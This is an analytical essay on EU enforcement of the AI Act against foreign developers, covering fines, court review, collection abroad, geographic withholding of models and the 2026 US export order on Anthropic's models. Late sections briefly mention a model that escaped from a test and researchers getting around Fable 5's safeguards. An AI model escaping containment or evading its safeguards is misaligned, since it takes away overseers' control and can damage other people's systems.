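Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The response may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes, and must be in an official EU language. A Chinese developer would also have to supply translations of any supporting documents written in Chinese. Three weeks is short for such a technical case, but the provider can ask for more time before the deadline expires.

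The implementing regulation does not give the provider a right to an oral hearing, unlike the procedure in competition cases.

Requests to restrict a model have a separate safeguard. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to comment before it acts. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

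### Time limits for fines

The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach. If the breach is continuing, the five years begin when the breach ends. The period restarts if the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings.

If a provider should have reported an incident in September 2026 but did so only on 1 October, the Commission would have until October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sent the provider questions about the late report in March 2027, the period would restart and run until March 2032. However often the period restarted, the Commission would have to decide by October 2036, ten years after the breach ended. Time spent on a challenge before the EU courts does not count towards these limits.

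Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts this period, with no overall limit. A developer that ignores a fine and stays out of the EU for five years may therefore still have to pay when it returns.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, the institution that includes both courts, "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Increases are rare, but in a 2007 cartel case the General Court's predecessor slightly increased the fine on the German chemical company BASF.

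Court review of a fine can take many years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court in 2017, the General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. Developers usually replace their AI models within a year or two, so a dispute about a model could continue for many years after the model has been replaced.

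The courts have unlimited jurisdiction only over fines, so if a provider challenges a restriction on its model, they can annul the restriction but cannot replace it with a milder one. The restriction stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. To get a suspension, the provider would have to show that its case is plausible and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime. Lost sales alone rarely meet that test, because courts can usually award compensation later.

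### Collecting a fine inside the EU

The EU can impose a fine just by issuing a decision, but it can collect the money only if the company pays or has assets that the authorities can seize.

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission enforce its fines in the member states without suing the company for the money. A national authority checks that the decision imposing the fine is authentic, and the Commission can then use that country's ordinary debt-collection procedures, such as freezing a bank account. National courts can hear complaints about how officials enforce the decision, but only the EU courts can suspend enforcement. A large company that challenges a fine usually pays it provisionally or provides a bank guarantee.

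OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have subsidiaries in Ireland, but a subsidiary's money does not automatically belong to its parent. If the Commission fined only the American parent, Irish officials could not just take the money from the Irish subsidiary's bank account. They could probably seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, or money the subsidiary owed the parent for using its technology. They could also claim payments that European customers owed directly to the parent. In competition cases, the Commission often avoids this problem by holding several companies in a group liable together. It is less clear that it could do this for AI fines, because Article 101 of the AI Act mentions only the provider.

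### Collecting a fine in the United States or China

Courts are generally reluctant to collect a foreign government's fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American version of the rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Courts apply it to some civil penalties as well as to criminal punishments. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court limited the rule to laws that punish an offence against the public, as distinct from laws that compensate a private person. A fine under the AI Act goes to the EU budget and compensates nobody, so the rule covers it.

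Most American states, including California, have adopted uniform legislation that makes it easier to enforce foreign money judgments. But it excludes fines and other penalties, so the Commission could not use it to collect a fine, even one upheld by the Court of Justice.

English courts have a similar rule. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where Article 299 has not applied to new Commission fines since Brexit. Chinese courts can recognise foreign civil judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but they would be unlikely to recognise an administrative fine from Brussels. A government could agree by treaty to collect the EU's fines, but the AI Act cannot impose that duty on the United States or China.

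### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI is an example of a company with nothing in the EU to seize. The American company collects photographs of faces from the internet, including those of Europeans, and sells a facial recognition service to police forces and other government bodies. The Austrian privacy group noyb reports that Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion images.

Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview roughly €100 million under the GDPR, according to noyb. France, Greece and Italy imposed €20 million each and the Netherlands €30.5 million, and most of the rest is penalties for failing to comply. Clearview did not challenge these decisions in court. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Firm Clearview AI Hit with Criminal Complaint in Austria* reports that the company has argued that the GDPR does not apply to it because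 it has no presence and provides no services in Europe. The Dutch authority replied that Clearview must comply because its database includes Europeans' data.

Clearview has not paid the fines, noyb says in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). According to noyb, the authorities have found no way to enforce them against a company that keeps its money and staff in the United States. This explanation is plausible, but noyb campaigns against Clearview, so its description of the company's motives deserves some caution.

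Regulators and campaigners have therefore looked for individuals to hold responsible. When the Dutch data protection authority announced its fine against Clearview in 2024, it said it would investigate whether the company's directors could be held personally liable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some breaches. According to noyb, if prosecutors accept the complaint and win, the managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

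Clearview has challenged a fine in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law closely resembles the GDPR. The British regulator imposed the £7.5 million fine in May 2022, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A lower tribunal found that Clearview's activities were outside the scope of the law, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that finding and confirmed that the regulator had jurisdiction. It returned the case to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). In December 2025 Clearview received permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). Even if the regulator wins, it will still have to collect the money from an American company.

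Unlike Clearview, the leading American AI developers have European offices, staff and paying customers, which they would put at risk by ignoring a fine. The closest equivalent to Clearview would be a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights for free and sells nothing in the EU. A fine would give the Commission little leverage over it, and a recall would not remove copies Europeans had already downloaded.

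Criminal proceedings like those in Austria probably could not fill this gap. The GDPR expressly leaves room for national criminal law, but the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and Article 101 provides only for fines on providers, not on their managers. The main consequence of not paying would come later, if the laboratory wanted to sell to European customers, because the Commission could then try to seize the money those customers owed the laboratory.

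## Withholding models from the EU

A developer that doesn't want to deal with the AI Office can keep its model off the EU market. Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all launched AI products in the United States that reached the EU later or not at all, and some developers publish weights under licences that exclude Europeans. There is little evidence so far that the AI Act caused these decisions. When the companies named a law, they usually named the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates the largest digital platforms.

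A developer that dislikes an EU rule has several options:

- It can follow the rule worldwide and sell one model everywhere.
- It can make a separate version for the EU.
- It can release the model later in the EU than elsewhere.
- It can release the product in the EU without some of its features.
- It can publish the weights under a licence that excludes the EU.
- It can decide not to release the model in the EU at all.

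A developer that never offers its model in the EU, or effectively excludes the EU in its licence, can stay outside the AI Act's rules on models. Delaying the model's release only postpones the developer's duties. Delaying a product or removing a feature may not affect those duties, because the underlying model may already be on the EU market. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became available in its web app in Europe 71 days later than in the US, but European software developers could use it through the API from the first day, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the British research organisation GovAI. If the Act's rules on models had applied then, they would have covered the model from that first day.

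The largest American developers now mostly sell the same models everywhere. GovAI found no model publicly released by Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU. That doesn't prove that EU rules changed those models, since all four companies had published safety frameworks before the Act's rules on models applied.

Separate EU versions are common in other software. Since 2024, Apple has let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival app stores because the DMA requires it. But there is no well-known case of a developer training a separate frontier model for Europe, presumably because of the cost. Developers usually change the software around the model instead. When Meta brought its AI chatbot to the EU in 2025, it initially offered only text conversations, without the image features available in the United States. The chatbot also arrived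 18 months late, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

### The assistants of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, four American companies launched AI assistants that carry out tasks for their users. The table below shows their status in early December. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) is the source of the dates for Muse, dots and Claude Duet.

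| Assistant | First launch | Available to EU consumers | Law the company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri AI | September | On Mac and Vision Pro, but not iPhone or iPad | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Muse | 8 September | Not yet | None known |
| OpenAI's dots | Late September | From 2 December | None known |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | 21 October, as a research preview | Not yet | None known |

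Apple blamed the DMA for delaying Siri AI in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, published in June, it complained that regulators had not accepted any of its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting other companies' assistants. The DMA requires Apple to give those assistants equal access to the iPhone and iPad, according to Heute's *Apple-KI*. The Commission rejects Apple's argument that the law prevents a launch.

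The AI Act is unlikely to be the cause of Apple's decision, because Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU and the Act's rules on models are the same for laptops and phones. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that Siri AI is also available in the UK, which suggests that the obstacle is a law specific to the EU.

OpenAI's delay looks different, because dots reached the UK on the same day as the EU, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026). The AI Act does not apply to services that OpenAI offers only in the UK, so a problem with the Act would not have forced it to wait there. Data protection law is a more plausible legal cause, because it is similar in the UK and the EU, and dots use information that people have already shared with ChatGPT (Schwarzenbach, *dots*, 2026). OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. It launched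 in Germany with local partners, including the comparison site CHECK24, and probably needed time to connect their services.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, told the American radio programme Marketplace that European consumers have to wait because of strict EU technology laws. This may be true of the assistants as a group, but it doesn't show which law, if any, held back Muse or Claude Duet.

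Companies may also delay products to put pressure on regulators. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman suspects that Apple hopes frustrated iPhone users will turn against the Commission, according to appgefahren's *Siri AI lässt Europa weiter warten*. The think tank CEPA reported that many European policymakers suspected the same of earlier delays by Google, Apple and Meta, while the companies insisted they were only being prudent. Both explanations could be true. Apple's statement is good evidence of which law it wants to change, but weaker evidence that it could not comply.

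Stan (2026) reported in June, in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, that Apple had given no date for Siri AI on European iPhones. Apple Intelligence, an earlier set of Apple's AI features, reached the EU about five months after other markets, according to Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026). Gurman considers a similar wait the best case for Siri AI, which would put its EU launch around the end of March 2027. Some Europeans would have had to wait anyway, because Siri AI works fully only in American English so far.

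### Licences that exclude the EU

In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Axios reported that Meta's concern was how the GDPR applies to training on Europeans' data, not the AI Act.

Meta carried out this plan through the terms of Llama 3.2, which it released that September. The terms withhold rights to the multimodal models from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. They could still use the text-only models. The Llama 4 terms of April 2025 contain the same exclusion, which covers the whole family because every Llama 4 model is multimodal.

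However, Meta lets Europeans use products that others build on these models. A company in Tokyo could build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in Germany without breaking Meta's terms. The terms therefore fall short of the explicit exclusion that PPC Land describes in its summary of the Commission's guidelines, so they probably do not keep Llama 4 outside the Act. Meta wrote the terms before the Commission published those guidelines, so it could not have drafted them to match.

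Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, goes further. Its licences for HunyuanVideo, a 2024 video generator, and Hunyuan-A13B, a 2025 language model, do not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and they forbid people to use the models or their output there. These terms come much closer to satisfying the exclusion rule because they also bar companies from building the models into products for Europe. The Commission might still object if Tencent did nothing to stop people in the EU from downloading the files.

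Tencent's licences do not name a law as the reason for the exclusions. The UK's exclusion suggests that the AI Act was not the only concern, since the UK has no comparable rules on models. All three excluded places have strict data protection laws, which could be a shared reason.

A more recent example is ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, whose licence apparently excludes the EU too. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents the model as an open starting point for other developers to train further, so Baidu clearly wanted outsiders to use it. The model has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for any token, and Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

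6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (3.35 × 10^13) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

This pre-training compute is a little over a quarter of the 10^25-operation threshold for systemic risk. Baidu published the weights from the end of pre-training, so there is no later training to count. It also released weights for a related model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). If Baidu made the Preview by training the same base further, reaching the threshold would have taken another 7.2 × 10^24 operations, about two and a half times the pre-training compute.

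Other models whose licences exclude the EU are also below the threshold. Meta reported 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which gives about 4.1 × 10^24 operations. The presumption of systemic risk therefore does not explain why these developers excluded the EU. They could have worried that the Commission would designate their models anyway, but it had designated none when they wrote these licences.

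The ordinary duties for general-purpose models are more likely to be part of the explanation. They generally apply to models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and ERNIE's training took about 28 times that. To release ERNIE in the EU, even under an open licence, Baidu would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. A developer that ignored European copyright opt-outs when it collected its data might prefer not to publish that summary.

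A licence that excludes the EU can leave a developer worse off if the Commission decides that the model is on the EU market anyway. The Act's lighter documentation rules for open models apply only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model freely, and a licence that bars everyone in the EU hardly does that. The developer would then probably need full documentation and an authorised representative, which it could have avoided with an ordinary open licence.

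### GovAI's study of 375 releases

GovAI's researchers collected data on 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared EU and UK release dates with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference. They found that 11% of the releases were late or never came out in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

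The study attributes 56 of its 68 cases mainly to regulation. (The total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to 67.) Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video had more difficulty than text products.

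The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the wording of the law can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI suggests that EU regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. If that is right, the Commission could reduce withholding under the AI Act by answering developers' questions early, without weakening the Act's rules.

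The press report *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) attributes the whole 11% to data protection, although the study's figure also includes delays with other causes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the DMA, Meta's to the GDPR and OpenAI's to the AI Act. But none of the AI Act's duties applied yet in November 2024, so the Act could at most have made OpenAI cautious about future rules.

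GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. But its researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers, as Figueiredo (2026) reported. The rules on models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

The study has not been formally peer reviewed. Public explanations for a delay often come from the company itself, which may find it convenient to blame a regulator. All four companies are American, so the data don't cover Chinese licences. A simple percentage also counts a minor release the same as a flagship. The EU has only once lacked access to the model ranked highest on a leading capability index, during the 71-day wait for the Claude 3 Opus web app, and the UK never has.

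### When leaving pays

A company's threat to leave the EU is more credible if it earns little there. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes a profit of 30% on its sales in every region. It refuses to comply with the Act, so it must either leave the EU or stay and risk a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Leaving pays if the expected fine is higher than the profit the company would give up:

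break-even probability = yearly EU profit ÷ maximum fine

| EU share of revenue | Yearly EU revenue | Yearly EU profit | Yearly chance of the maximum fine above which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €4 billion | €1.2 billion | None, since the result is 200% |
| 2% | €400 million | €120 million | 20% |

The company with 20% of its revenue in the EU would lose less by paying the maximum fine every year than by leaving. For the company with 2%, a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine is enough to make leaving worthwhile. If the fine were only €200 million, the probability would have to exceed 60%.

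Turnover cancels out of this calculation if it is above €500 million. At a 30% margin, the break-even probability is then ten times the EU's share of revenue. Below that turnover, the maximum fine is fixed at €15 million, which gives small companies more reason to leave. At the same margin, a developer with a turnover of €50 million and 2% of its revenue in the EU makes a profit of €300,000 a year there, which would equal the expected cost of a 2% chance of the maximum fine.

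The calculation leaves out the option of complying. Suppose the company with €120 million in EU profit could remove the risk of a fine by spending €50 million a year on compliance. It would keep €70 million by complying and nothing by leaving. If it stayed without complying and faced a 20% chance of the maximum fine, it would also keep nothing on average. Leaving is better than complying only when compliance costs more than the EU business earns. That could happen if the company had to retrain a model or delay its release everywhere, but it is less likely if the company only had to write reports and run tests.

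An average profit margin also understates what the company would lose by leaving the EU, because its spending on training would not fall. If serving European customers costs 40% of what they pay, leaving would reduce the company's profit by 60% of its EU revenue. That is €240 million in the second example, which doubles the break-even probability to 40%. For the same reason, a laboratory that loses money overall may still want to keep its European customers.

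A developer that left the EU market could also lose customers elsewhere, because multinational companies may prefer a supplier whose model they can use in every office. Competitors would gain its European customers and might keep them if it returned. The developer could still be fined for breaches committed before it left.

The Commission could restrict a model, so a company that stayed in the EU could lose its sales there as well as pay a fine. The GDPR and other EU laws add further costs and fines, and a company might leave because of the total even if the AI Act alone would not justify it. A developer can also decide separately for each model, and keep selling its older models in the EU while withholding the newest.

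The calculation also assumes that the company would pay a fine. A developer with no assets or sales in the EU might ignore the Act instead of excluding the EU.

### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, although the EU requires this only for products they sell in the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a book in 2020. For example, a manufacturer with one production line may find it cheaper to make every product to the strictest standard than to make two versions.

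Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to set strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers, who mostly stay in Europe, rather than capital, which investors can move. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat the EU separately from their other markets.

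Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to AI in a 2022 report for GovAI. They expected at least parts of the AI Act to have a Brussels effect, particularly on large American technology companies. Much of their argument concerns the cost of offering different versions of an AI product. They were writing about the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

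For a model developer, the usual comparison is between one model that complies everywhere and two different models. Geographic blocking adds the option of selling one model that doesn't comply and giving up the EU. A developer that wants to maximise its profit will therefore comply worldwide only if:

cost of complying worldwide < the smaller of (cost of a separate EU version) and (EU profit)

The cost of complying worldwide includes any sales the developer loses elsewhere because the rule makes its model worse or later.

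Suppose an EU rule requires a safety evaluation that costs €30 million, and training a second model would cost €1 billion. The developer needs to evaluate its model only once, however many countries it sells in. It will run the evaluation even if it earns just €120 million a year in the EU, and customers everywhere will get a model that has passed.

Suppose a different rule makes each developer remove some of its training data, and the resulting weaker model reduces its sales outside the EU by €300 million a year. The developer with €1.2 billion in EU profit would still comply worldwide, but the one with €120 million would block European users and keep the data.

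Training one model for Europe and another for everyone else is expensive, but refusing Europeans access costs very little, which weakens Bradford's last condition. A developer usually knows its customers' countries from their accounts, payment details and internet addresses. Apple has even allowed Siri AI on its European customers' Macs while withholding it from their iPhones.

The other conditions hold only in part. The EU is a large market, but a developer cares about its own sales there, which may be small for a Chinese laboratory. European consumers can't move, so a company that sells to them can't escape the Act by relocating its headquarters. The AI Office's capacity is doubtful, however, because its staff is so small. The EU's safety rules are also not much stricter than what some developers already do voluntarily or because of California's SB 53, so the EU may get the behaviour it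 wants from them without having caused it.

The Brussels effect therefore seems most likely for duties that a company can perform once for all its markets, such as testing a model or protecting its weights from theft. It is less likely for rules that limit training data or delay a launch. If an EU rule took three months to satisfy, a developer could release the model in the United States first and in the EU three months later.

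Bradford also describes a second form of the effect, in which other governments copy EU law. A company that already meets the EU's standard has some reason to support this, because its domestic competitors would then face the same costs. A company that withholds its models from the EU has no such reason, so withholding also makes foreign governments less likely to copy the rules.

### What withholding does to the risk

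Keeping a model out of the EU prevents harms that depend on Europeans using it. If hospitals in Spain can't use a model, it can't give their doctors bad advice. A chatbot with few users in the EU also has less chance to manipulate voters there, although people abroad could still use it to write propaganda for Europeans.

Withholding a model does much less to reduce the most serious risks that the Act covers. A criminal outside the EU can use a withheld model to attack a European bank. A disease engineered with a model's help would spread across borders regardless of where the developer sold subscriptions. A model that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident, can damage European computers even if it has no European customers.

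Geographic blocks also let some users through. European consumers increasingly used virtual private networks to reach blocked AI tools, according to Fortune (2025), and guides to getting around the restrictions on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, spread online. If a developer publishes the weights and only the licence excludes the EU, anyone in Europe can break the licence and run the model on their own computer, and the developer may never find out.

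The AI Office loses information about a model that stays outside the Act, because the developer does not have to notify the Commission, report incidents or let evaluators test it. If the model is closed and good at cyberattacks, Europe may face nearly the same risk while its authorities know much less about it.

Withholding a model can also make Europe less safe. Attackers can use a model that finds security flaws, but banks and software companies can use it to fix the flaws first. If the model is kept out of the EU, European defenders can't do this, while attackers elsewhere might still have such a model. A developer could give access only to selected defenders, much as Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber to selected organisations in 2026. But the Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying even one European bank on commercial terms would probably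 place the model on the EU market and trigger the duties.

The Commission's power to restrict a model has the same weakness. A model removed from the EU market can still cause harm from outside, just like one that was never offered there. The restriction makes the world safer only if losing European customers persuades the developer to fix the model or stop offering it elsewhere. The threat is strongest against companies that earn a lot in Europe, which already have the most reason to comply.

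## How the US and Chinese governments can limit EU enforcement

A government can prevent a willing developer from cooperating with the AI Office by forbidding it to share a model or its records with foreigners. A government can also threaten to retaliate against the EU, which may make the Commission reluctant to use its powers. The United States has repeatedly threatened the EU over its technology laws. In June 2026 it also blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models, though not because of the AI Act. China has restricted the transfer of data to foreign authorities since 2021.

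### The dispute over access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to vetted organisations that could use the model to fix flaws before criminals exploited them. About 40 organisations had access at first, and the UK's AI Security Institute was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

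After weeks of talks with the Commission, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access on 31 May. The two sides still had to agree on the terms. Info.sk reports that they had not settled what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. ENISA's spokesperson told Pulcini, writing in *Cybersicurezza*, that the agency still had no access around 10 June. The delay therefore began before the US government intervened.

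On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either version, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality at such short notice.

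The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the problem far more serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

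The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first for a group of US organisations, while Anthropic talked to the government about access for its other partners. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

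By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and the Commission's spokesman confirmed that ENISA would not get it. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has publicly explained why. The British institute did not get it either, which LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes to a White House request that American developers withhold their models from the institute. The US government had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

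Neither report mentions ENISA, so the request may not explain why ENISA was excluded. American policy did not prevent all foreign testing. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Sfrijan's *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA also had access to Astra. Anthropic may have made its own decision about Mythos 5.1.

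### The legal basis of the US order

The order was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first making a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the letter cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
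- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The rule on military intelligence is a weak basis for a worldwide ban, because such a ban would also cover users with no connection to military intelligence, such as a hospital in Denmark. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and to a bill in Congress that would extend export controls to remote access.

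Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument based on the export regulations. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release" of the technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or source code. The rules also do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This counts against a reply the government could make, that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

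Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. He wrote before the letter became public. A customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court, but the judge may find the case moot now that the department has withdrawn the order.

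These doubts mostly concern access through an API. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The US government could therefore most easily defend an order that blocked access to weights, which is the access EU evaluators would learn most from. Export controls might apply even if the weights stayed on a server in Virginia and evaluators in Brussels read them over a secure connection.

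Christakis (2026, *The Anthropic episode*) argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, since the order applied to every foreign country, Americans lost access too, and it lasted less than three weeks. But an order can stop an EU evaluation without targeting the EU. The US government also kept some influence after lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

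### Whether Article 92 could have compelled access

The Commission could not have used Article 92, its power to demand access for an evaluation, during the dispute in May, June and July because, as Stan notes, that power began only on 2 August. Article 92 is also meant for checking a provider's compliance or investigating a model's systemic risks, whereas ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, was negotiating for access to test a powerful hacking tool.

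From August, the Commission would have had a fairly good case for demanding access to Mythos 5, even if Anthropic objected that it had not placed Mythos 5 on the EU market. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, and it was selling Fable 5 in the EU. The Commission treats later versions as part of the same model's life, and it may demand any version that the provider's employees use. It could have asked for Fable 5 without its safeguards, which would be much the same as Mythos 5. The argument would also apply to Mythos 5.1 if it shares a model with Fable 5.1, its public counterpart.

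There is no sign that the Commission tried this. It would have had to consult the AI Board and adopt a formal decision. ENISA got its access through negotiation less than six weeks after the power took effect. The power may have helped in those talks, but nobody involved has publicly said so.

### Whether a foreign prohibition excuses a refusal

The AI Act has no exception for cases where the Commission demands a model's weights and the US government forbids the developer to show them to foreigners. In *Wood Pulp*, a competition case about foreign producers who coordinated prices, the American companies pointed out that US law permitted export cartels. The Court of Justice saw no conflict between US and EU law, because US law did not require the companies to form a cartel. A developer under a binding export order would have a much better argument than those companies. A developer that had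 only received a request from the White House would not, because it would still be free to comply with the Commission's demand.

EU law also recognises force majeure, abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances that a company could not have avoided even with all due care. Anthropic had to obey the June order as soon as it received it, so it could hardly have prepared. Due care would probably include applying for an export licence. If the US government refused one, the Commission would struggle to justify a large fine as proportionate.

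American courts have also had to decide what to do when foreign law forbids a company from complying with their orders. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company could not produce bank records because Swiss law forbade it. The US Supreme Court held that a judge could not dismiss the company's lawsuit for failing to produce the records when it had tried in good faith to comply. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American judges from ordering it. Under these rulings, a court can uphold a demand and still excuse a company that cannot meet it. EU courts don't have to follow these cases, but the approach would suit the AI Act.

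The EU would also find it awkward to argue that foreign laws forbidding companies to comply with its demands never matter, because its own laws restrict compliance with some foreign demands. A 1996 regulation bars companies in the EU from complying with certain American sanctions, and the GDPR limits when they may hand personal data to foreign courts and authorities.

A US prohibition protects a provider less against a market restriction than against a fine, because Article 93 does not require the provider to be at fault. If the Commission had serious concerns about a model it could not evaluate, it could try to restrict the model in the EU. An American company would then lose its European customers because of the US order, which would give it a strong reason to ask Washington for a licence.

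### Tariff threats and visa bans

The US government has also objected to EU technology laws themselves. Most of its steps so far have been threats, and most concerned laws other than the AI Act.

| Date | Step | Status | EU rules concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | President Trump orders officials to consider tariffs over foreign digital taxes, rules and fines | Threat | Digital taxes and the laws on online platforms |
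| April 2025 | The US Mission to the EU objects to the draft Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg | Diplomatic protest | AI Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports | Threat | Digital taxes and the laws on online platforms |
| September 2025 | Trump threatens a Section 301 case after the Commission fines Google €2.95 billion | Threat | Competition law |
| 16 December 2025 | The US Trade Representative names nine European companies that could face fees or restrictions | Threat | EU digital rules in general |
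| 23 December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans from the United States | Measure taken | Digital Services Act and other efforts against harmful online content |

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate whether a foreign government's policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, and if so, impose tariffs or restrict services. An investigation can end without either measure. In 2020 the Trade Representative announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods over France's digital tax, but suspended it before it took effect. Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs does not authorise tariffs.

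The best known of the five people subject to the visa bans is Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who was in charge of digital policy when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The others run organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. The State Department accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor speech, but the bans still show officials working on the AI Act that the US government is willing to penalise individuals.

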